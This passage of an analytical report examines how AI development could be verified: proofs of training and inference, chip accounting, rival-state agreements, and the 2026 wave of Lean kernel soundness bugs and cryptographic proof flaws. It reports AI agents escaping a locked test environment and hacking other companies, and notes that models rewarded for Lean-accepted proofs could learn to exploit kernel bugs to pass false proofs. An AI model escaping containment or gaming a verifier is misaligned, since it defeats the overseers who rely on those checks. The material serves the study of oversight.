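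Proofs of inference and training help verify the work a developer declares, but ruling out undeclared work requires accounting for all the hardware. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the developer's proofs account for 6.5 million, the other 700,000 could be idle time or a secret training run on nearly 1,000 chips for the full 30 days. Baker and colleagues count chips because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space for inspectors to find.

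Inspectors can look for the missing hours in several ways. Power meters show roughly how hard the chips are working, although a small job can fall within the margin of error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic in and out of a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matches that traffic, which it could not do if a secret job had used the connection. Someone would still have to make sure nobody carried the results out on a disk.

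Another idea is to test a chip's memory. If the declared job and random data from the inspector together fill the memory, there is no room for a second model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Baker outlined this idea at the workshop.

Inspectors can also visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

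The claim that no other run took place is a problem for premise 4 of the replacement argument, which requires a check that adds no new trust. Checking this claim requires trusting whoever installs the meters, guards the doors and counts the chips. The claim is not a problem for premise 2, because it is easy enough to state formally.

### Proofs of training

Some laws regulate models according to how much computation went into them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it took more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators rely on developers to report the figure.

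Much of the work on checking such reports goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed that inspectors rerun parts of declared training runs and that authorities track AI chips from the factory onwards. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for training models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues later reported an estimate that the proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

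Existing systems handle much smaller jobs. Xia and colleagues describe one that proves single steps of a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another kind of proof takes less computation, and the amount does not grow with the length of training. It shows only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, not how the developer trained the model.

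In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the high cost comes from the way earlier systems work and is not a fundamental limit. Their design covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its data, starting weights and training procedure. It can add a promise, such as a maximum amount of computation.
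2. The auditor picks random examples from the committed data, and the developer proves that it carried out one training step on them as declared.
3. During training, the developer commits to intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network, which the auditor ideally owns, hash the data passing between machines.
4. Once the developer can no longer change this record, the auditor picks random steps and random numbers within them. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the work, and proves that the chosen numbers match the record and follow from the declared procedure.

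Random checking provides most of the saving. If at least 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them at random will miss every error only about once in a hundred billion billion attempts.

For a $100 million training run of a model with 405 billion weights, the team estimates that verification would add 2 to 10% to the cost. Most of this comes from making the chips add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can repeat a step exactly. The team measured that slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2%, but on a model with only 7 billion weights, using eight GPUs. The proofs would cost about $326,000 for about 10,600 checks, nearly all of them small.

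These checks provide much less certainty than a proof of the whole run. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps and the auditor examines 1,000. A developer that altered 1% of the steps would escape detection about once in 23,000 attempts, but one that altered a single step would escape 99% of the time. Planting a hidden trigger might require altering only a few steps.

Thorough checks also cost more. Proving one whole training step takes about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and costs $14,000, so proving 1,000 steps would cost $14 million. Proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training itself.

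Checking a limit on computation is far cheaper, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000, because a large violation is hard to hide. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, about half its steps use examples missing from the commitment. Seven random checks would catch this 99% of the time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a good case that proofs of training are possible in principle, but they have yet to show that such proofs are practical, and nobody has built the full system. They list 13 open problems and think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years. The riskiest problem concerns backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust each weight. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use, even for a model with a million weights. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, models that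 route tokens to different experts, and training across several data centres, all of which have become more important for leading models.

Even a perfect proof of training would cover only one run. After proving that the run stayed below the limit, the developer could copy the finished weights to another data centre and train them further without invalidating the original proof.

### Agreements between rivals

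A customer usually has some trust in a supplier, but rival states may have none in each other, so agreements between them are a good test of what evidence can do without trust. Demand for such agreements has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026).

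Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI by combining six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- power meters and other sensors
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer could in principle help with all four of their questions. Three layers that each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation would together expose it 87.5% of the time if they failed independently. But a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. If inspectors would catch 99% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, the state will build a hidden one and escape detection 80% of the time.

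*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that the search for hidden data centres would fail first as dangerous models came to need fewer chips. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

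Sales records help investigators trace advanced AI chips, because a few companies make almost all of them. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain untraced. If a state hid its chips, inspectors could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

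The studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that some obligations would be much easier to verify than others:

| Obligation | Evidence that could support it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only tested models from declared data centres | Proofs of inference or repeated runs, with a record of all traffic | Models running elsewhere |
| Keep training below a computing limit | Advance commitments, network devices and random checks | Hidden data centres and later training |
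| Test every large model before wide release | Tests run on the committed weights | Whether the tests measure the danger |
| Avoid a banned kind of research | Whistleblowers, interviews and auditors | Experiments that need few chips |
| Keep humans in control of certain weapons | Inspection and intelligence | States' reluctance to open weapons to inspection |

Research is hard to police because it can take little equipment. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Many of the 28 measures Scher lists therefore depend on people. One is to place full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978.

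For AI in weapons, the obstacles are also political. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules for mobile devices in such sensitive areas face severe political challenges. In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither government has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

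States could begin verifying AI agreements before better cryptography is available. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. This depends on governments being willing to allow such access and to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so.

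The technical layers are at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo says it is testing network devices and repeated runs on a single rack of chips. Amodo builds such equipment and so has an interest in its success, but it too expects verification to need whistleblowers, audits and intelligence.

### Decisions about what to build, disclose, prove and stop

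Even if inspectors could account for every chip, the developer would still have many decisions to make. In early 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because it was concerned that the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. In either case, a proof could have established which model was running, but not how the company would respond.

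The company has discretion in Baier's sense, since outsiders cannot specify the right response in advance. They may still not need to trust its good will if law, liability and publicity give the company strong enough reasons to act well.

Law works best when it governs what a company discloses and proves. Legislators could require companies to report every case in which an AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer. They could also let a regulator choose which replies a company must prove, so that the company could not pick only flattering ones. Such laws need someone to reveal violations, and paying people who do so can help. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

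Liability can cover situations that no rule describes, because a court can decide afterwards whether the company acted reasonably. But the threat of damages is a weaker deterrent when the possible harm is far larger than the company could pay for, or when nobody can trace the cause.

Critics can hold a company to what it says publicly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the proposal calls for AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Agreement matters because a company that stops alone may lose ground to competitors that continue.

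A company's fear of fines, lawsuits or embarrassment may be enough to secure disclosure and proof, because concealment leaves evidence that employees or investigators can find.

Decisions to build or stop are harder to handle this way. When a model does something unexpected, perhaps only a few employees will know, and any penalty for a bad decision will come later, if at all. Until outsiders find out, their safety depends on the judgement and good will of those employees, even if they would not choose to trust them. A government could shorten that period by placing an inspector in the company with the power to halt a training run, but the inspector would have discretion too.

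## When a verifier accepts a false proof

Premise 3 of the replacement argument is that if a verifier accepts a proof, the statement is true. In July 2026, Lean accepted a proof that the Collatz conjecture, which had been open for nearly a century, is false. A second program, which another developer had written to check Lean's work independently, also accepted it. The proof was invalid, and it passed because each program had a bug.

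### What an accepted proof depends on

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to establish its claim. For verified software, this includes the specification, the verification tools, and the underlying libraries, operating system and hardware (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*). The trusted base excludes most of what goes into making a proof, including any AI system that wrote it, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the result.

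Even when the specification is right, a verifier can accept a false proof because of an error in the theory, in the verifier's code, or in something that code runs on or connects to, such as a compiler or an arithmetic library. An error in the theory means that the rules themselves permit a false conclusion. In 1971, for example, the logician Per Martin-Löf proposed a system with a type that contained all types, and Jean-Yves Girard soon derived a contradiction from it. An error in the verifier's code means that the rules are sound but the verifier does not follow them.

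In a proof assistant, any of these errors can be disastrous because a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose a flaw lets someone prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number shows that 0 equals that number, so all numbers are equal. The rules of logic extend this to all other statements, so someone could "disprove" the Collatz conjecture using a flaw unrelated to it.

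### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The conjecture concerns a procedure that takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes that Ramana Kumar produced the supposed disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour later, and a corrected version came out the same day.

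The mistake was in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. Because this definition puts trees inside the list type, the kernel generates a helper type. If the outer type in such a definition had a parameter that its members never used, the parameter was left out of the helper type and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a contradiction.

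Someone writing ordinary Lean would not have hit this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source code checks the expression first. Kumar's file used metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file run its own code, to skip that check and send the definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. He describes the error as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

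The second program was nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. It checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated flaw. In one kind of expression, it failed to verify the name of a type. The false proof had an expression of this kind in the place that the kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's flaw, and the latest version no longer had it.

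Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that AI models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

### The bugs that followed

The Collatz proof came amid a series of bug discoveries. Lean (2026) had released a fix for another kernel bug on 22 July, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit that bug, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Lean's developers recommend checking proofs from untrusted sources with a tool called comparator, which keeps the two apart and so protected its users from that bug. But Lean described the Collatz bug as exploitable even through comparator.

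Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more mistakes. Lean's release notes of 10 August list twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes from July. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, and two of those bugs affected users of comparator who did not also run an external checker.

Lean fixed two more soundness bugs on 21 August. One came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test it uses is conservative, so it sometimes misses a real equality. To save time on these frequent checks, the kernel kept a record of the results. If it had found that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A and C as equal, even when the test itself would have rejected them. The result of a check could therefore depend on which checks came before it. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to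 construct two different false proofs.

Several errors from the same summer were in the software around the kernel. Lean's runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs, counts the references to each object. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make this counter overflow, corrupt the memory and make the kernel accept a contradiction. Some Linux versions of Lean also used an old arithmetic library that could give wrong answers in rare cases. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports another memory error in the runtime, which kirancodes found by feeding random inputs to a verified data-compression program.

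Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a mismatch between two versions of one function in Lean. When the function was used to extract text at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code gave the whole original text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one had an extra entry showing that the proof relied on the compiler. A reader who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have missed this warning.

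Rocq, the proof assistant that Claude used for its proofs about open-source libraries, also had a soundness bug that summer. Rocq sorts types into levels to avoid a contradiction that Girard found. Users can switch off the check on these levels within one module of a file, and it should come back on when the module ends. Red Hat (2026) recorded in August that Rocq showed the check as on while the kernel still did not apply it, which made Girard's contradiction possible again. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs of this kind that goes back to version 8.0, when the program was still named Coq.

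The number of reports in 2026 probably reflects how hard people were looking more than a decline in quality. AI had made it much easier to search a kernel for mistakes, and anyone who wanted to exploit those mistakes could use the same models.

### Whether a second checker helps

Lean keeps each proof as a complete object that other programs can check. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks this is a poor use of memory. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares it to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

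De Moura drew the opposite lesson two days later. He argued that because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, a second checker still makes a false proof harder to construct, provided that users keep both programs up to date. Later events mostly support him. Nanoda caught all the mistakes in the first batch that Selsam reported, and it rejected both false proofs that exploited the kernel's record of equalities. These were bug hunters' tests rather than attempts to deceive anyone, but they are examples of what Paulson had not seen. However, the second bug fixed on 21 August led to a false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted.

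The fewer mistakes two checkers share, the more the second one adds. Suppose each wrongly accepts 1% of false proofs, or 100 out of 10,000. If their errors are independent, the second checker accepts only 1% of the 100 that got past the first, so one false proof in 10,000 gets past both. If they share all their flaws, the same 100 get past both.

Even a small overlap in two checkers' mistakes can let many more false proofs through. Suppose each checker accepts 100 false proofs, 10 of them because of a shared flaw, and the rest of their mistakes are independent. About 11 false proofs then get past both checkers, the 10 shared ones and, on average, slightly less than one other. That is about 11 times as many as if all their mistakes were independent.

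Some of Lean's checkers share flaws. lean4lean, a project that aims at a formally verified kernel, had copied its treatment of these definitions from the official kernel. It therefore had the same flaw, and using it to double-check the Collatz proof would have given no protection. In late November 2026, a public test called the Lean Kernel Arena had results for 36 Lean checkers and 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers still accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of the nine accepted the same one, although the names suggest that some of the six are related. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. That is good evidence that they no longer have the flaws these tests cover, but weak evidence that they have no undiscovered flaws.

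The percentages also assume that false proofs turn up at random, as honest mistakes might, but an attacker chooses them. Kumar's file combined two unrelated flaws, so independence alone did not stop it. A second checker still helps against an attacker because both programs must have usable flaws at the same time, and each fix forces the attacker to search again.

Training could produce such attacks without a human attacker. Developers reward AI models for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model that found a kernel bug by chance would be rewarded for a false proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods specialists who give their names as Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers take 48 hours or more to find the flaw.

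Kumar's proof would have failed that test, because both human reviewers and Claude could see that it cheated. Thomas, who is betting against, expects more kernel bugs but thinks that exploits break easily. For instance, when someone rewrites the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof. The false disproof attracted scrutiny because it appeared to settle a famous problem, but few people would examine a million-line proof about an image library.

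Paulson's remedy is to put fewer features in the kernel. Isabelle builds recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in building them cannot create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq put such features in the kernel, where Lean's Collatz bug and several earlier Rocq bugs arose. Paulson admits that building them outside the kernel is "like breaking rocks", and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Breitner has since developed a tool that translates some of Lean's complicated definitions into simpler ones for checking. The tool also rejected both false proofs based on the record of equalities.

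### Missing equations in cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic verifier checks that certain equations hold, and people have to choose those equations. Suppose a program computes the square root of 25, and a proof system calculates modulo 101. Finding a root with equations is awkward, so the prover supplies a number *s* and the verifier checks that *s*² = 25. The number 5 passes, but so does 96, because 96² = 9,216, which leaves the remainder 25 when divided by 101. If the program is supposed to return 5, the programmer has to add another condition, such as *s* being at most 50. Without it, a dishonest prover can continue the computation with 96 and produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

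Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that missing conditions like this are by far the most common problem. They collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, the family of short proofs to which zkSNARKs belong, from reports published between 2018 and 2024. They sorted them by the part of the system where each occurred:

| Part of the system | Vulnerabilities | Of these, able to make a false proof pass |
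|---|---|---|
| Circuit: the equations that represent the program | 99 | 94 |
| Backend: the code that produces and checks proofs | 23 | 17 |
| Integration: the application around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
| Frontend: the compiler that prepares the equations | 6 | 2 |

In 95 of the 99 circuit vulnerabilities, the equations accepted values they should have rejected. Programmers had, for example, forgotten to restrict an input or incorrectly translated ordinary program logic into equations. Chaliasos and colleagues conclude that these systems are not "just math", although many people think of them that way.

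The counts do not measure how often real proofs are false. Most of the vulnerabilities came from security audits, and many had no demonstrated attack. The team knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system at the time, though it noted that attacks can be hard to detect in systems that hide their data.

A 2026 flaw in OpenVM was of the same general kind. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces proofs that a program ran correctly on a simulated processor. One of its libraries helps these programs check pairings, which are operations on elliptic curves that many signatures and SNARKs depend on. Because the full check is slow, the prover supplies a number that shortens it. The library did not confirm that this number came from the permitted set, so a dishonest prover could make any false pairing equation pass. A program that used the library to verify signatures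 could have accepted forged ones.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports that the company's AI auditor found the flaw, now numbered CVE-2026-46669, after more than nine and a half hours of scanning, and that people on the team then confirmed it. General-purpose AI models had already reviewed the same code and labelled several findings critical or high-risk, but none were exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that the models failed because they examined each module separately, while two modules that are each provably secure can be insecure together. OpenVM's developers fixed the library in version 1.6.0. The proving system itself did not have the flaw, so programs that never used the library were unaffected.

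### Gaps in what has been verified

Formal verification can rule out missing equations if someone completes it. In October 2025, Succinct, which develops the virtual machine SP1 Hypercube, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the equations for 62 processor instructions. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

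Of the other 11 instructions, three had no theorem, and six had theorems relying on unfinished proofs. Four of those six also had the wrong specification, which described an instruction that reads two or four bytes as if it read one. One theorem was vacuous because a copying error made it assume that the same number was both 0 and 1. The last theorem assumed that certain valid inputs never occur. Of the 62 instructions, Nethermind handled 41 and properly proved 40, while Succinct handled 21 and properly proved 11.

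Gunton first noticed the problem with the excluded inputs by running a standard set of processor tests. SP1 left out a step of one jump instruction, so its prover crashed on some valid programs. Succinct corrected this in its next release. The error was a failure of completeness rather than soundness, and Gunton reports no false statement that SP1 would have accepted. Even the instruction with the vacuous theorem had the right equations. But anyone who relied on the announcement believed that 11 instructions had a guarantee they did not have. Outsiders were able to discover this because the Lean code was public, and they had help from an AI system that listed every theorem and its assumptions.

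### A weakness in the theory

Cryptographers usually justify the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces random questions with hashes, by assuming that the hash function is perfectly random. A real hash function is a short public program, and *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed how a dishonest prover can exploit the difference.

The attack works on a standard proof system that chains sumchecks from a program's output back to its input. The program being proved can contain a copy of the hash function that generates the verifier's challenges. It can then compute the challenge for its proof and produce intermediate values that pass that one check, even though the output is wrong. Switching to a different hash function does not prevent the attack if the proof system can handle programs complex enough to compute the new function. A verifier that follows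 the published method correctly can still accept the false proof.

The team also showed that an attacker can rewrite almost any program so that it gives the same result as the original on every input, but the verifier accepts a proof of a false result for it. Testing the rewritten program would reveal nothing wrong. Users would have to examine how it worked, and an attacker could make that very difficult.

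Researchers had known for decades that Fiat–Shamir could fail, but only for protocols designed to fail. This protocol was in practical use, and the company Polyhedra added defences to its proof system after the team contacted it. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier still considers the circumstances highly contrived and does not expect the result to lead to real-world attacks. The attacker does need a program built for the purpose, so users are safer when the provider has to prove a program that outsiders have already examined than when the provider can design the program and keep it secret.

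### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. They found none in the verified protocols, although they specifically searched there. Known bugs in comparable unverified systems include many protocol bugs.

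The connecting code failed because the verified part relied on false assumptions. For one server, the assumption was that a single network read would always return a whole request, so the server crashed when a request arrived in pieces. For another, it was that the network never lost or duplicated messages. One of the tool bugs was more alarming because an interruption at the wrong moment could make the tool report that an incorrect program had passed.

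The study covers only three research prototypes, and the team did not look for bugs in operating systems or hardware. A 2026 dispute suggests that commercial products have similar problems. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that promotes its use of formal verification. Cryspen accused its critics of bad faith and published a long response about the strengths and limits of formal verification.

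These cases suggest that errors are most common where people connect a proved part to everything else, such as when they translate a program into equations or assume how a network behaves. Errors in the theory are the rarest. The Lean bugs of 2026 fit this pattern less well, because many were in the kernel. But bug hunters had aimed their AI systems at the kernel, and the number of bugs found in any part of a system depends partly on where people look.

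### Whether a fix repairs old proofs

Read strictly, premise 3 is false, because Lean's kernel and nanoda have each accepted a false proof. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a statement is very probably true if its proof passes an up-to-date verifier that capable people have tried hard to break. Passing such a verifier is still much better evidence than most claims about software have.

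In formal mathematics, once developers have corrected a kernel, anyone can also use it to recheck every old proof. False proofs that exploited the mistake will fail, and genuine proofs that did not depend on it should still pass. Most of Lean's kernel bugs in 2026 required deliberate trickery, so they gave mathematicians little reason to doubt theorems that honest people had proved in the ordinary way. The failures of 2026 seem to be repairable and do not seem to discredit the method in this field.

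Cryptographic proofs are harder to repair. If a proof system omitted an equation, its old proofs contain no evidence that the equation held. The provider has to produce new proofs, and may no longer have the data needed to make them. Suppose the researcher with the medical questions has published results based on 1,000 replies with accepted proofs, and someone then finds that the proof system omitted an equation. An updated verifier can protect the next study, but the researcher cannot tell from the old proofs whether any of the 1,000 replies came from a different model.

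## Whether checking the checker ever ends

One way to guard against a faulty verifier is to prove it correct, but something has to check that proof, and if another program does so, that program could be faulty too. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) describes this as an infinite regress. We can be only as confident in a proof as we are in the verifier that checked it, so nobody ever reaches a complete guarantee. Premise 4 of the replacement argument requires a check that adds no new trust, and it is hard to see how that premise could ever be true if every check brings in a new checker.

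### A flaw that appears in no source code

Programmers met this problem early in compilers, which translate human-readable source code into machine instructions. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can carry a flaw that no one could find by reading its source code.

Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's harmless example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab in the language C. To add support for it, a developer writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler contains the number, so the next version of the source can use \v in place of 11. The number disappears from the source, but every later compiler still contains it.

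Thompson hid an attack in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any user.
2. He added a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it put both changes into the result.
3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

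From then on, anyone could read the source of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, but every compiler built from that source would contain the attack. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote it. A flaw in a chip's built-in instructions would be even harder to find.

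Criminals have used simpler versions of the idea. David A. Wheeler recounts in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that in 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Apple's programming tools, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps.

### Compiling twice

Wheeler's dissertation of 2009 develops a defence that Henry Spencer had first suggested. Suppose a developer has a suspect compiler, A, that was supposedly built by compiling its own published source. The developer finds an unrelated compiler, T, and does the following:

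1. Compile A's source with T. The result, B, contains different instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source describes.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, A and B both compile code as the same source specifies. Given the same input, they should produce the same output, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's attack and T does not, B and C will not contain it, so C will differ from A.

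This test works only if A's source describes a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. T must be able to compile that source and must not contain an attack that affects the test, but it can otherwise be slow, buggy or even malicious. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it does anything harmful. A doctored chip could also defeat the test, and Wheeler considers chips fundamentally harder to compare than files.

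Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had corrupted on purpose. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for rebuilding an operating system from source, later used three versions of GCC on three systems and got identical files. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three versions had so much in common.

When Wheeler announced the dissertation on a mailing list, Gadi Evron (2009) replied that the chain of trust could go on forever, "until at some point you take something on blind faith." Wheeler accepts that everyone has to trust others. His method doesn't end the regress, but it reduces how much trust is needed. Earlier defences only changed which compiler people had to trust completely. With his method, an attacker has to corrupt several compilers at once, and the defender can choose them after the attack.

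### Lean's verified kernels

Lean's developers faced the same problem after the kernel bugs of summer 2026. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean came with four checkers besides the official kernel: nanoda, lean4lean, and two new ones, con-leche and con-ron.

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all of it can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche should never accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes like those in the official kernel. Con-leche is also no slower, executing about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

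The guarantee depends on several things outside con-leche:

- The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug there could have let a mistake through.
- The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent.
- Lean's compiler and runtime turn con-leche's source into a running program, and either could introduce an error that the source does not contain.

Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into the programming language Rust, protects against compiler and runtime errors. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, used AI to translate it, then used a tool named Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that Rust's compiler or runtime has the same error as Lean's, so a false proof should fail at least one of the two checkers. As in Wheeler's method, a second compiler guards against faults in the first.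 But Aeneas works through Lean, so its proof about con-ron relies on the official kernel again.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes an earlier attempt that would have avoided a proof about the whole checker. The checker would produce a proof in a simple version of set theory for every step it took. Users would then know that each theorem it accepted was sound, even if the checker had mistakes elsewhere. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow.

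Mario Carneiro's lean4lean may become the third verified kernel. Its code follows the official kernel closely, so a proof about it would also be evidence about the official kernel, which has no such proof. The unfinished work has already helped find errors. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports one in a lemma from his earlier pen-and-paper study of Lean's logic, although the main consistency result survived. A later version of the paper adds that the verification led to the discovery of a soundness bug in the official kernel. De Moura expected the work to take a few more months. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

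### Why some assumption must remain

A cleverer proof could not remove the assumption about set theory without adding another. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent formal theory including basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel's argument, in outline, begins by constructing a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this theory does not prove G". If the theory is consistent, it does not prove G. The theory is strong enough to reproduce that reasoning, so it proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do.

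Suppose someone proved in Lean, with no outside assumption, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. Since con-leche is meant to accept whatever Lean's logic allows, this would amount to a proof in Lean that Lean's own logic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, such a proof could exist only if the logic were inconsistent. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency, so the proof would be no evidence that the logic is consistent.

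The extra assumption has to come from a stronger theory. The same limit applies to HOL Light, an older proof assistant. *HOL in HOL* (2026) recounts that John Harrison proved its kernel consistent in two ways, each time using a theory that assumed more than the one he was proving consistent. He first removed the kernel's axiom that infinite sets exist and proved the weakened version consistent in full HOL Light. He then proved the full kernel consistent in HOL Light with an added axiom about a very large set.

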